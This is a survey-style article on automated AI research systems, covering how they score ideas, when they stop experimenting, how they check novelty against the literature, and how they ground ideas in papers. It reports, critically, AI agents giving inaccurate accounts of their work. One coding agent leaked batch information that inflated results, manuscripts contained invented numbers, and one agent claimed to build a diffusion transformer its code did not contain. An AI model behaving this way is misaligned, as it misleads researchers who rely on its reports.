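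The final instructions require the agent to list at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, then look in other fields for problems these technologies make solvable. This is a sensible way to seek novelty without accepting a low chance of success, because it targets ideas that have gone untested for lack of the technology rather than because they are bad.

### The score that selects ideas

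Fujimura's agent scores each candidate from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, but only five count towards the total: impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. A higher feasibility score doesn't raise the total, but if a candidate scores 2 or less for feasibility, the agent has to narrow the question and score it again. This prevents high originality from making up for low feasibility, much as Kim and Runco's multiplication does.

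Rewarding questions with unpredictable answers need not lead to failed experiments, because an uncertain answer is a risk only if one of the possible answers counts as failure. The agent must also state, for each possible answer, which decision would change and in which direction. A system that can use either answer has less incentive to force a positive one.

Co-Scientist has no fixed formula for a good idea. Its default criteria include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety, and it ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, a method from chess. A language model stages a debate between two hypotheses and picks a winner, and the ratings then change according to how surprising the result was. In the standard version,

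$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the current ratings, $E_A$ is A's expected score, $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. New hypotheses in Co-Scientist start at 1,200. With $K = 32$, a common value in chess, a hypothesis that beats another newcomer gains 16 points, and one that beats a hypothesis rated 1,600 gains 29.

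The system compares the top hypotheses through debates of several turns and the others in a single turn, and it is more likely to pair similar hypotheses. Between comparisons, one agent revises, combines or simplifies the top hypotheses, while another checks hypotheses for flaws and earlier publication. Gottweis and colleagues found that giving the reviewing agent a search tool prevented hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible. Comparing hypotheses in pairs is probably a good choice too, because Bao and colleagues found that a web-searching judge's assessments of novelty matched scientists' more often when it compared two hypotheses directly.

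An Elo rating only records which hypotheses the model chose over others. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, but ratings could rise this way without the hypotheses becoming more likely to be true. There is little evidence from outside the tournament. Experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 goals, and Co-Scientist had the best average rank. Its average was 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 each system would get if all four were equally good. The experts rated its outputs 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

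The laboratory results are more informative. From 30 top-ranked proposals for using existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists chose five drugs, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates without any earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. The lower success rate for the more novel candidates fits the argument from prior odds, but a difference between three in five and one in three could easily be chance. KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against the non-cancerous control cells, but two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control.

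DeepScientist makes the trade-off explicit. Weng and colleagues treat discovery as Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best option when every test is expensive. Such a method keeps a cheap approximate model of the results (a surrogate), uses it to choose the next test, and updates it with the outcome. In DeepScientist the surrogate is a language model that reads a database of published findings and the system's own earlier results. It gives each new idea three scores from 0 to 100, for utility ($v_u$), quality ($v_q$) and exploration value ($v_e$). The system then tests the idea with the highest value of

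$$w_u v_u + w_q v_q + \kappa v_e$$

Larger values of $w_u$ and $w_q$ favour ideas that already look good, while a larger $\kappa$ favours ideas from unfamiliar areas. Suppose $w_u$ and $w_q$ are both 0.5. A safe idea scores 80 for utility, 80 for quality and 20 for exploration, and a strange one scores 50, 50 and 90. The safe idea wins by 84 to 68 when $\kappa = 0.2$, but the strange one wins by 140 to 100 when $\kappa = 1$.

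In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the exploration term comes from a calculated uncertainty that shrinks as data arrive. Here it is another score from a language model. The formula therefore lets designers easily adjust how much the system explores, but it lacks the original method's mathematical guarantees and works only as well as the model can identify ideas worth exploring.

### When to stop experimenting

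The template-free AI Scientist ends its first stage when a prototype runs, and its second when training has stabilised and the code works on at least two datasets. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out. None of these conditions requires the new method to improve performance, so the system was able to produce a paper about a penalty that did not help, although it favours branches that perform better along the way.

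Jr. AI Scientist has a stricter rule, running ablations and writing a paper only after its method beats the baseline. It first runs four attempts in parallel until one works without bugs. It then makes up to 50 further attempts, each modifying either that first version or the best one so far, and stops as soon as a working version beats the baseline. This ensures a kind of feasibility, since every finished paper describes a method that ran in a real codebase and outscored the original.

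The rule introduces selection bias, which can be large. With the 5% false-positive rate used earlier, 50 independent tries at a worthless idea would produce at least one win 92% of the time, though the system's actual tries build on one another. The rule also tends to exaggerate the gain, because the system stops when luck is likely to have been favourable. New random seeds would help little for two of the three baseline papers, because their methods involve no training and the luck lies in whether a change happens to suit the test data. Miyai and colleagues accept that some of their successes may be chance discoveries that would not carry over to other datasets. They also tried about ten ideas for each baseline to get one that worked.

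Bugs can also produce false improvements. One baseline paper was about distinguishing images of known categories from all other images. By convention, test code in this area handles images in batches that contain only one of the two kinds. The coding agent often normalised the scores within each batch, which leaked information about the kind of image in the batch and falsely improved the results. An expert would see the fault at once. Iterating until the score improves favours this sort of error, because the search continues after a bug that lowers the score but ends after one that raises it. Miyai and colleagues found no leaks of test data in the three papers they finally selected, but they had checked the code by hand.

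DeepScientist also writes up an idea only after it beats the baseline, but it then runs further analyses, including tests on new datasets, which is a real safeguard. It generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and ended with 21 successes. The count alone can't show that the successes were real, since a false-positive rate of 2% would yield 22 from 1,100 worthless ideas. The size of the gains is better evidence. On a test of identifying which agent caused a multi-agent system to fail, accuracy rose from 17% to 47%, which is hard to attribute to luck. A 1.9% gain in a language model's speed is much easier to get by choosing the best of several hundred attempts.

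In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models the same small training program and 100 rounds each to improve it. The loop kept a change if it lowered the trained model's error on validation data and discarded it otherwise. Each of the six had 22% to 28% of its changes kept. They differed much more in breadth, the share of rounds in which they altered a setting or combination of settings they had not altered before. Breadth ranged from 22% for GPT-5.5, which often kept adjusting the same settings, to 48% for Kimi K3.

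Models that explored more broadly ended with larger improvements (correlation 0.79), but with only six models this is not statistically significant (p = 0.063). The share of changes kept correlated negatively with the final improvement (−0.63), which is even less certain. Changes to new settings made up 37% of the rounds and 63% of the total improvement. This may be partly because almost every setting is new early in a run, when the easy gains are still available. Zhao and colleagues also used only one task and did not test whether making a model explore more would improve its results.

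Still, the pattern makes sense for this kind of loop. A failed change wastes only one short run, after which the program returns to its previous state, so a high success rate may just mean that the model is making cautious changes. However, "new" here means only that the model has not tried a setting before in that run, and researchers may already know the setting well.

### Which outputs people see

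Human selection can make a system look more reliable without changing the system. For the workshop test, Lu and colleagues submitted three template-free manuscripts, which were among 43 papers under review. The penalty paper averaged 6.33, above the acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's researchers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

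People had already selected the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose manuscripts whose ideas fitted the workshop, whose code implemented the idea and ran without errors, and whose formatting was correct. They did not select for novelty. Lu and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others and at a greater total cost, but a user would then have to find the good ones. The success rate of one in three applies to manuscripts that had passed human inspection, and even this inspection missed the overlap in the penalty paper's data.

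Jr. AI Scientist's results also come from selected papers. DeepReviewer, a language model trained to imitate expert reviews, gave three of them an average of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 3.30 for papers from the template-based AI Scientist, 3.25 for AI-Researcher and 2.75 for the template-free AI Scientist. Two other systems scored higher than those three systems, the better of them at 4.50. Miyai and colleagues had picked the best of six papers for each of three baselines, but all 18 averaged 5.30, so selection accounts for only a small part of the lead. A narrow starting point and a better coding agent may each account for more of it, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

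For one baseline, the human selectors chose a paper that DeepReviewer rated 6 over versions it rated 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-rated versions contained more invented numbers and unsupported claims. Selecting by DeepReviewer's score would have made the published sample less reliable.

Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI, rejected papers from an earlier version of the system. The conference's reviewers, also language models, found the novelty moderate and the improvements limited. Miyai and colleagues agreed, saying that a system built to extend a baseline will inevitably produce somewhat incremental work. They added that people had been involved in most of the papers the conference accepted.

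Fujimura avoided selecting among results by reporting five consecutive runs. All five produced a complete paper, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level. Fujimura disclosed that the decision to count the first run, a pilot, was made only after seeing three of the later results. The sample is small, but it at least reflects what a user of the system would get.

### The cost of checking

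How bold a system should be depends heavily on the cost of a failed test. If a test costs $c$ and a share $p$ of ideas succeed, each success costs $c/p$ on average. At one success in 50, each success costs 50 cents if a test costs one cent, and $500,000 if a test costs $10,000. Raising the success rate to one in ten saves 40 cents per success in the first case and $400,000 in the second. Choosing less novel ideas to raise the success rate is therefore worthwhile when tests are this expensive, but there is little reason to do it when they cost a cent.

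*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, in which a system looks for a program that scores well on a precise measure. In both of these fields, checking a candidate takes almost no resources, and systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only partial information.

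The accuracy of a check matters as much as its speed. A computer-checked proof has a false-positive rate close to zero, and in Ioannidis's formula this makes nearly all positive results true, however unlikely the ideas were initially. A mathematical system can therefore try unlikely ideas and still report reliable results. A fast but faulty check makes results less reliable, because the system can try many ideas quickly and will keep those that pass only because of the fault, as the batch error in Jr. AI Scientist shows.

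Machine learning falls between mathematics and biology in the resources needed to test an idea. DeepScientist used over 20,000 GPU hours, or about 18 for each idea it tested and 950 for each success. A well-equipped laboratory can supply that much computing time, but it is too much for blind search, so Weng and colleagues used a formula to select which ideas to test.

Selecting which ideas to test matters even more in laboratory biology. Gottweis and colleagues call large-scale experimental validation of Co-Scientist's hypotheses infeasible, and their experts narrowed 30 leukaemia proposals to five before anyone tested a drug. Google has since extended the system to full research cycles in which it operates laboratory equipment, as Torres (2026) reports in *No. 023* of the newsletter The Hallway Track. This automation can save labour, but it doesn't make cells grow faster. Where tests remain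 slow, a system has to reject most of its ideas without testing them, and its main evidence for doing so is the published literature.

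## Searching the literature to discard ideas already published

A novelty check, which searches for earlier versions of an idea, takes far fewer resources than an experiment, so it makes sense to run one before writing any code.

The filter in the first AI Scientist is a simple example. A language model reads the idea and writes a search query. Semantic Scholar returns up to ten papers, each with its title, authors, venue, year, citation count and abstract. The model compares them with the idea and either states whether the idea is novel or writes another query, for up to ten rounds. A program then looks for a fixed phrase in the model's text to label the idea as novel or not. If the model never states a decision, the idea counts as novel, according to Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*.

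This procedure doesn't test whether an idea is sound. If nobody has published an idea because it obviously can't work, the search finds nothing and the idea passes. Using the literature this way steers a system towards new ideas, but any gain in reliability has to come from other methods.

### An old technique passes as new

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the first AI Scientist. They ran it on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. They gave it a short program that trains a simple recommender on film ratings, and two example ideas of their own. The system proposed ten more, and its filter labelled all twelve novel.

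One of the ten was "micro-batching for energy-efficient SGD". Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model by adjusting it repeatedly, each time using a small batch of the data. Micro-batching, an established technique, divides these batches into smaller pieces. Beel and colleagues attribute the error to the filter's reliance on matching keywords. It probably arises partly because authors rarely mention routine techniques in their abstracts, and the model is given no other part of a paper's content. A query that combines micro-batching with energy use may then return no close match, which the filter treats as evidence of novelty.

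Unusual wording can't explain every published idea the filter missed. One of the two example ideas was e-fold cross-validation, a recent method that saves energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data. Semantic Scholar had indexed papers that used this exact name, but the filter still passed the idea, and the resulting manuscript did not cite those papers. The filter had occasionally rejected ideas in earlier trials.

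Five of the twelve experiments (42%), including the one on micro-batching, never ran because of coding errors. The system usually made few changes to the supplied program, adding about 8% to its length in the first round and less in each later round. Code that ran could still be wrong. For example, the e-fold experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used only one, and the system didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. It then reported that e-fold performed better, which is impossible because the method can only save energy.

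The seven completed experiments produced seven manuscripts. Four contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated sections or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median manuscript cited five works, and only 5 of the 34 references across all seven were from 2020 or later. In one manuscript, a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds was described as a success in saving energy, although memory use had risen.

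The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it missed their most serious faults and cited lesser ones, such as the use of a single small dataset. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, four of which human reviewers had accepted. Its rejections of the system's papers are therefore weak evidence that it could recognise bad work.

Beel and colleagues compared the output to that of an undergraduate rushing an assignment, but were impressed by how little it cost. Each manuscript cost about $6 in model fees and took three and a half hours of human work. Their test covered one topic, one dataset and one starting program, so the failure rates may not apply even to other uses of the same system.

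### Experts look for the sources

Twelve ideas in one field can't show how often old ideas go undetected. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for existing work similar to each one. This test is more demanding than asking for a novelty score, because a reviewer can give a high score without searching.

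The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one. That figure counts only cases verified with the source papers' authors, and including unverified claims raises it to 36%. Verification matters because someone told to find a source may settle for a loose resemblance. The experts may also have missed sources, so even the 24% figure could be too low.

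The documents reused ideas but not their wording. One proposal described an existing method in new terms, such as "resonance graph", that a search for the original paper's vocabulary would not find. The generating pipeline's built-in filter had removed only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors and found them inadequate. The detectors' main difficulty was finding the source, more than comparing a document with it.

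The AI Scientist's developers have argued that many uncited overlaps of this kind are omissions that human authors also commonly make. That is a reasonable reply to an accusation of plagiarism, but a system that repeats published work has still wasted its experiment.

### Comparing ideas by their parts

Shahid and colleagues designed Idea Novelty Checker to improve both retrieval and comparison. It searches Semantic Scholar by keyword and by titles that a matching paper might have. It also compares the whole idea with passages of about 500 words from papers, which may find techniques that abstracts omit. A second program encodes the meaning of the idea and the papers as numbers and keeps the 100 papers closest to the idea.

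A language model then re-ranks those papers by how well they match the idea on four facets: application domain, purpose (the problem to solve), mechanism (the proposed solution) and evaluation (how the researchers would test it). Papers that match on every facet come first, followed by those that share the idea's domain and purpose. Finally, a model reads the top ten papers and 15 expert-labelled examples, and decides whether the idea is novel.

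An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them in a new domain. Under this rule, micro-batching could count as novel if nobody had applied it to recommender systems. Beel and colleagues accept that some of their twelve ideas may be new to recommender systems but regard many as incremental. A novelty check's error rate therefore depends partly on how its designers define novelty.

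Shahid and colleagues report that their method agreed with experts about 13% more than the prompt from Si and colleagues' ideation agent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.52 to 0.59. But accuracy on the 32 test ideas rose only from 78% to 81%, a difference of one idea. The AI Scientist's prompt had a kappa of only 0.05, though it reached no conclusion on 18 of the 32 ideas. The test counted those as "not novel", whereas Shahid and colleagues say the full system treats such ideas as novel by default.

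All the prompts received the same ten papers, so this comparison does not test the new retrieval method. Shahid and colleagues tested retrieval separately, on 58 ideas known not to be novel, most of them taken from published papers. The full system rejected 90% of them. With a re-ranker that judged general relevance instead of facets, it rejected 14%, and with keyword search alone, 5%. The jump from 14% to 90% is surprising, because the two versions shared about eight of their top ten papers. If the result holds up, one or two well-chosen papers can determine whether the system rejects an idea. The test also contained no novel ideas, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

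Other systems compare texts more mechanically. *LigBench* (2026) calculates a novelty score from two parts:

$$s_{\text{final}} = 0.7\, s_{\text{sim}} + 0.3\, s_{\text{LLM}}$$

Here $s_{\text{sim}}$ is based on the idea's similarity to papers retrieved from Semantic Scholar, and $s_{\text{LLM}}$ is a language model's estimate. If both were on a ten-point scale, an idea rated 9 for dissimilarity and 3 by the model would score 7.2 overall. An old idea in unfamiliar words could therefore score well even if the model identified it as old.

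### When the judge has the right papers

Better retrieval won't be enough if models misjudge the papers they find. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested how well models judge novelty, using 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers at the time had scored each paper's novelty, and Schopf and Färber converted the scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They gave seven language models each idea along with the related work cited in its paper, about 25 papers on average, so the models didn't have to search.

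None of the models correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas in the lowest category. They mostly answered 3 or 4. The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100 on F1 averaged over the five categories, a measure that penalises both missed ideas and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 18, given the size of each category. The models' answers were off by at least 0.93 points on average, while always answering 3 would have been off by 0.86. Yet their written reasons largely matched the reviewers' arguments, so a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that the model's rating is right.

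These were older models, and the reviewers' scores had mixed novelty with significance. In June 2026, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria tested newer models on research questions instead, in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers, based on each paper's contributions and the gaps it identified in earlier work. They then gave six models the earlier papers behind each question and asked for five new questions. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared the best of the five with the paper's own question.

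Two human experts also judged which question was less obvious in 50 cases, without knowing where the questions came from. GPT-5.5 generated the model questions in these cases.

| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred the model's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

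The two experts agreed with each other in only 60% of cases, so neither is a perfect standard, but both preferred the authors' questions, while both LLM judges preferred the model's. The experts' preference is more striking because taking the best of five gave the model an advantage. Bao and colleagues had already found weak agreement between LLM judges and scientists, and this result also shows that the LLM judges favoured machine-written questions.

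The experts said that many of the model's questions were phrased like research gaps but were narrow and tied too closely to the background papers. Text similarity did not reveal this, because two different embedding models both placed the authors' questions closer to the background papers than those from any of the six models. A filter that rewarded textual distance would have favoured the questions that experts considered more obvious.

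### Passing old ideas and rejecting new ones

A novelty check can wrongly pass an old idea or reject a new one. Most of the evidence so far concerns old ideas that pass, because they lead to proposals and papers that people can inspect.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with newer models. Its test set came from ICLR 2026 submissions. The "novel" group contained 154 highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The "not novel" group contained 145 poorly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised. Sternlicht and colleagues removed the experimental results from the abstracts, then gave the edited abstracts to three kinds of checker: the AI Scientist's search agent, Idea Novelty Checker, and a plain prompt that stated criteria for novelty but allowed no search.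 Four of the researchers had worked on Idea Novelty Checker, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

The counts below follow from the F1 scores that they report separately for each group.

| Checker | Language model | Unoriginal papers passed (of 145) | Original papers rejected (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83 (57%) | 14 (9%) |
| AI Scientist's agent | GPT-5.4 | 9 (6%) | 126 (82%) |
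| Idea Novelty Checker | Claude Opus 4.6 | 105 (72%) | 11 (7%) |
| Idea Novelty Checker | GPT-5.4 | 113 (78%) | 10 (6%) |
| Plain prompt, no search | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 (22%) | 26 (17%) |
| Plain prompt, no search | GPT-5.4 | 10 (7%) | 85 (55%) |

The AI Scientist's agent passed most of the unoriginal papers when it used one language model and rejected most of the original ones when it used the other. Designers who upgrade the model behind a filter could therefore reverse its main error without noticing. The plain prompt with Claude Opus 4.6 had the best balance and cost $14 for the whole set, compared with $30 for Idea Novelty Checker and $78 for the AI Scientist's agent with the same model.

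Idea Novelty Checker did poorly partly because its definition of novelty is generous. It counts a paper as novel if it differs from all earlier work in one facet, but reviewers can still find such a paper routine. The searches also excluded anything published after February 2025 so that the checkers wouldn't find the test papers themselves, and this hid some real predecessors. The test used only clear cases, and ideas of middling originality are presumably harder to judge.

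If a system generates mostly old ideas, passing old ideas as new does more harm than rejecting new ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas are new. At the rates in the table, Idea Novelty Checker with Claude Opus 4.6 would pass about 93 new ideas and 650 old ones, raising the share of new ideas only from 10% to about 12%. The plain prompt with the same model would pass about 83 new ideas and 200 old ones, raising the share to 29%. It would also reject about 17 new ideas, but that is a small loss if the system can easily generate more.

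The loss is more serious if the check tends to reject a particular kind of new idea. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which showing GPT-5.4 five related abstracts turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Five of the ideas were novel, and for some of these the model matched each component to a different paper and dismissed the combination, which it had accepted as new before it saw the abstracts. A checker that reasons this way would have rejected Don Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, because both halves had already been published.

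The other five were unoriginal ideas written by a language model. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 correctly classed them as routine combinations of known methods. With the abstracts, it called each idea novel on the grounds that none of the five supplied papers covered the whole idea. It made the same mistake in the micro-batching case, but here the search made its judgement worse by displacing its existing knowledge. The instruction to assess originality relative to the supplied papers probably contributed.

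More searching did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did with five abstracts, and worse than Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt's wording mattered more. When GPT-5.4 had to choose between a highly rated human idea and a machine-written one, it chose the human idea in 93% of pairs if the prompt mentioned that conference reviewers had found one of the two novel, and in 41% if it did not, with ties counted as failures in the latter figure.

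These tests measure wrongful rejection on finished papers that reviewers had praised. In a working system, a rejected idea normally leads to no experiment or paper, so the error is hard to detect. To measure how often it happens, researchers would have to sample the discarded ideas and search for earlier versions by hand, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did for the documents that had not been rejected.

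## Building ideas and experiments from retrieved papers

Papers can also supply parts of an experiment's design. A paper's stated limitations point to an open problem. Its experiments show which baseline, dataset and metric researchers in the field accept, and its code, if public, provides a baseline that already runs. Without these, the system has to invent each part, as the template-free AI Scientist did with the synthetic data in the penalty paper.

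Published results also show how large an effect to expect, and so how large the experiment must be. Suppose good methods have each gained one or two percentage points on some test, and the baseline answers 75% of the questions correctly. With 500 questions, the standard error of that accuracy is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/500}$, or about 1.9 points, so one comparison on this test can't reliably detect a gain of the usual size. A system that retrieved these results before designing its experiment could use more questions. It would also have reason to look for a bug if its own method gained 20 points.

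Jr. AI Scientist gets most of this from a single baseline paper. Other systems draw on many papers, and they differ in how much of each paper they pass to the stage that designs the experiment.

### Reference papers and working code

AI-Researcher, a system from the University of Hong Kong, starts with a reading list. In the tests Tang, Xia and colleagues describe in *AI-Researcher*, the list holds 15 to 20 references connected with a published paper, along with datasets for the task. The system uses the list to find at least five code repositories, chosen for qualities such as recent updates, good documentation and relevance, and then downloads the corresponding papers. It breaks a research idea into small concepts, then finds each concept's formula in the papers and the code that implements it. The resulting notes pair the mathematics with working code, and the planning and coding agents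 build from them.

The system can also generate its own idea. It drafts five research directions, ranks them for novelty, soundness and potential, and develops the best one. Tang and colleagues tested the system with an idea taken from the published paper, and again with only the references and datasets. On a small set of tasks, the code ran to completion in every case. A judging agent scored the code's correctness at 2.5 out of 5 when the system was given the idea and 2.25 when it generated its own. Across the whole benchmark, 93.8% of the projects ran to completion with Claude models, but average correctness was only 2.65.

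Pairing formulas with code should make it harder to implement the wrong method, and Tang and colleagues say it greatly reduces the risk of invented content. They did not run the system without the references, though, so the size of this benefit is unknown. It doesn't eliminate the problem. In one project, a GPT-4o model reported building a diffusion transformer, a kind of image generator, when its code contained an ordinary vision transformer and no diffusion.

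CodeScientist, from the Allen Institute for AI, limits ideas to what its own tools can build. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) first tried generating ideas from papers alone, but nearly all of the ideas were too complex or open-ended for the system to carry out. Some needed models or test sets that the input papers mentioned but the system could not download and modify. The researchers therefore added to the prompt summaries of ten "codeblocks", which are short vetted examples of common tasks such as calling a language model, drawing a plot or loading a test environment. In each prompt, they combined these summaries with two papers drawn at random from 57 on agents and virtual environments, and asked the model to combine the papers' ideas, extend them or challenge their assumptions.

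One CodeScientist experiment, for example, built on a paper in the collection that had measured how accurately language models predict the next state of a virtual environment. The system proposed testing whether a model's confidence in such predictions matches its accuracy, and found that the two were only weakly related. The paper supplied the task and an obvious gap, but the system could not access the paper's dataset and had to collect its own data from an environment it could run.

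An expert chose 50 ideas from about 2,000, selecting ones that looked workable and different from one another, and added brief comments to each. The system tried each idea five times, and 41% of the 250 attempts finished. It flagged 19 of the 50 ideas as having interesting results. Three outside reviewers read the papers on these ideas, and a majority judged 13 of the 19 papers at least minimally sound and new. One of the researchers then read the code and repeated the experiments with more data, which left six. Three of the seven that failed this last step had reported gains that disappeared in the larger experiments. In another, an agent that supposedly consulted a graph of its surroundings never used it and picked its actions at random.

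Several experiments also used baselines that were far too weak. The codeblocks included a ReAct agent, a standard design that alternates between reasoning and acting, yet one experiment compared an improved ReAct agent with an agent that acted at random. The system therefore has to choose the right baseline as well as have access to it. The expert's contribution also mattered, since in an earlier trial without human input, only 2 of 100 ideas led to a result that passed internal review.

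### A graph of problems, methods and results

AI-Researcher and CodeScientist leave little record of how a paper led to an idea. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Creative AI Researcher (CAR), which is designed to keep such a record. CAR writes a research proposal and leaves the experiments to another system.

For each topic, a language model searches Semantic Scholar repeatedly, by keyword, by similarity to a paper already found, or by following a paper's references. The model scores the results for relevance, and CAR keeps up to 20 papers whose full text it can get. The scoring instructions favour papers that propose a new method and show it beating baselines, and penalise surveys and analyses, so the collection probably contains few reports of failed methods.

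A model then extracts entities from each paper and adds them to a graph. The entities include problems, methods, datasets, metrics, results, claims and limitations, each with a technical description. A triple $(s, r, o)$ links two entities, where the subject $s$ stands in relation $r$ to the object $o$, as when a method "outperforms" a baseline. If too many entities in a paper lack links, the model proposes more links. Merging entities that have the same type and name connects the papers. Yu and colleagues did not measure how accurately the model extracts this information, and an error in reading a paper could carry over into every idea on that topic.

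The graph then stays fixed, and each idea starts from a fresh copy. An ideation agent can read the descriptions of entities, list their links, and send one question to a search agent that explores the graph. The ideation agent develops the idea with four operations, which Yu and colleagues took from theories of creativity. A program checks each operation before applying it.

| Operation | What the agent does | When the program accepts it |
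|---|---|---|
| Bisociate | Connects two entities through a new one | Both entities are in the graph with no direct link between them, and the connecting entity is not yet in the graph |
| Analogize | Applies a relation from one pair of entities to another pair | The relation is the same, the pairs share no entity, and at least one entity in the second pair is in the graph |
| Explore | Links an existing entity to a new one | Exactly one of the two is already in the graph |
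| Elaborate | Makes the description of a proposed entity more specific | The agent itself proposed the entity, and any added link leads to an entity from the literature |

The agent must justify every new link in writing, and each operation must refer to a particular method, result or claim rather than a whole paper. If an operation breaks a rule, the agent gets an error message and tries again. Its instructions require at least three accepted operations before it writes the proposal. The proposal must list the literature entities it builds on. CAR saves this list and all accepted and rejected operations in a record that Yu and colleagues call a trace.

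One published trace covers the topic "unsupervised learning", or learning from data without labels. The agent began with HuBERT, a model that learns from unlabelled speech, and diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Both were in the graph without a link between them, so the agent could bisociate them through a new concept, "latent target diffusion". It then drew an analogy, reasoning that step-by-step denoising "progressively disambiguates" a statistical inference and proposing that latent target diffusion does the same for a model's representations of its input. Next, it used the explore operation to add "trajectory consistency regularization", a name that suggests a penalty on denoising steps that disagree with each other. It elaborated this concept and linked it to data2vec, a method for learning from unlabelled data. The proposal listed three of the four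 literature entities that these operations had attached to, and five others that the agent had read about.

This trace shows which published methods the idea combines and at which step each new concept was added. The four rules check the form of an operation, not whether the combination would work. With GLM-5.2, one of the two models tested, most rejections were for leaving out a new entity's type or description.

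CAR's bisociate rule also favours coining a concept over noticing that two known facts fit together, because it requires the connecting concept to be new. Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome through blood viscosity, which both literatures already discussed, so CAR would reject his idea as a bisociation. The agent could still propose a direct link between fish oil and the syndrome as an analogy.

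Yu and colleagues also checked 1,600 ideas from CAR and its variants for invented sources. Of the 16,820 literature entities listed in the proposals, all but one had appeared in the agent's records before it wrote the proposal. The agent had therefore come across almost everything it cited, but it might have reached the same ideas without that literature.

### Scores on 40 topics

Yu and colleagues compared CAR with four other ways of generating ideas on 40 topics, ten each from the computational, physical, life and social sciences. Each method produced up to five ideas per topic. Three LLM judges scored short versions of the ideas for originality and feasibility on a scale of 1 to 10. The Research Ideation Agent in the table is the one Si and colleagues built for their 2024 study.

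| Method | Use of literature | Originality (GPT-5.4) | Feasibility (GPT-5.4) | Originality (GLM-5.2) | Feasibility (GLM-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | None | 6.38 | 4.38 | 5.60 | 3.76 |
| Research Ideation Agent | Retrieved papers for about half of the ideas | 7.16 | 4.37 | 6.45 | 3.40 |
| The AI Scientist, first version | None | 4.69 | 7.90 | 5.66 | 6.29 |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | Its own search | 6.13 | 6.02 | 6.29 | 5.39 |
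| CAR | Graph from up to 20 papers | 6.75 | 4.97 | 6.89 | 4.59 |

Retrieval alone did not make ideas more feasible. With both language models, the first AI Scientist scored highest for feasibility, even though its ideation stage used no literature in this comparison. The Research Ideation Agent, which uses literature, did no better than a single prompt.

The prompts probably explain much of this pattern. In the Research Ideation Agent's prompt, the designers say they "love unhinged ideas that sound crazy" and ask for methods as different as possible from existing work. The agent therefore uses papers as examples of what to avoid, which is closer to a novelty check than to grounding. The AI Scientist's prompt calls for ideas that the model can "feasibly investigate" and specifies that no additional datasets or resources will be available. Like the codeblocks in CodeScientist, this gives the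 model information about its available resources.

The approaches also produced different kinds of ideas. Three people labelled a sample. All 24 ideas from the Research Ideation Agent were for new methods, as were 21 of the 24 from the single prompt, but only 5 of the 24 from the AI Scientist. Half of the AI Scientist's ideas were for studies and a third were for resources such as datasets, with some ideas counted under more than one label. Analysing something that exists is usually easier than developing a new method, so some of the AI Scientist's lead in feasibility may come from the kinds of projects it proposed.

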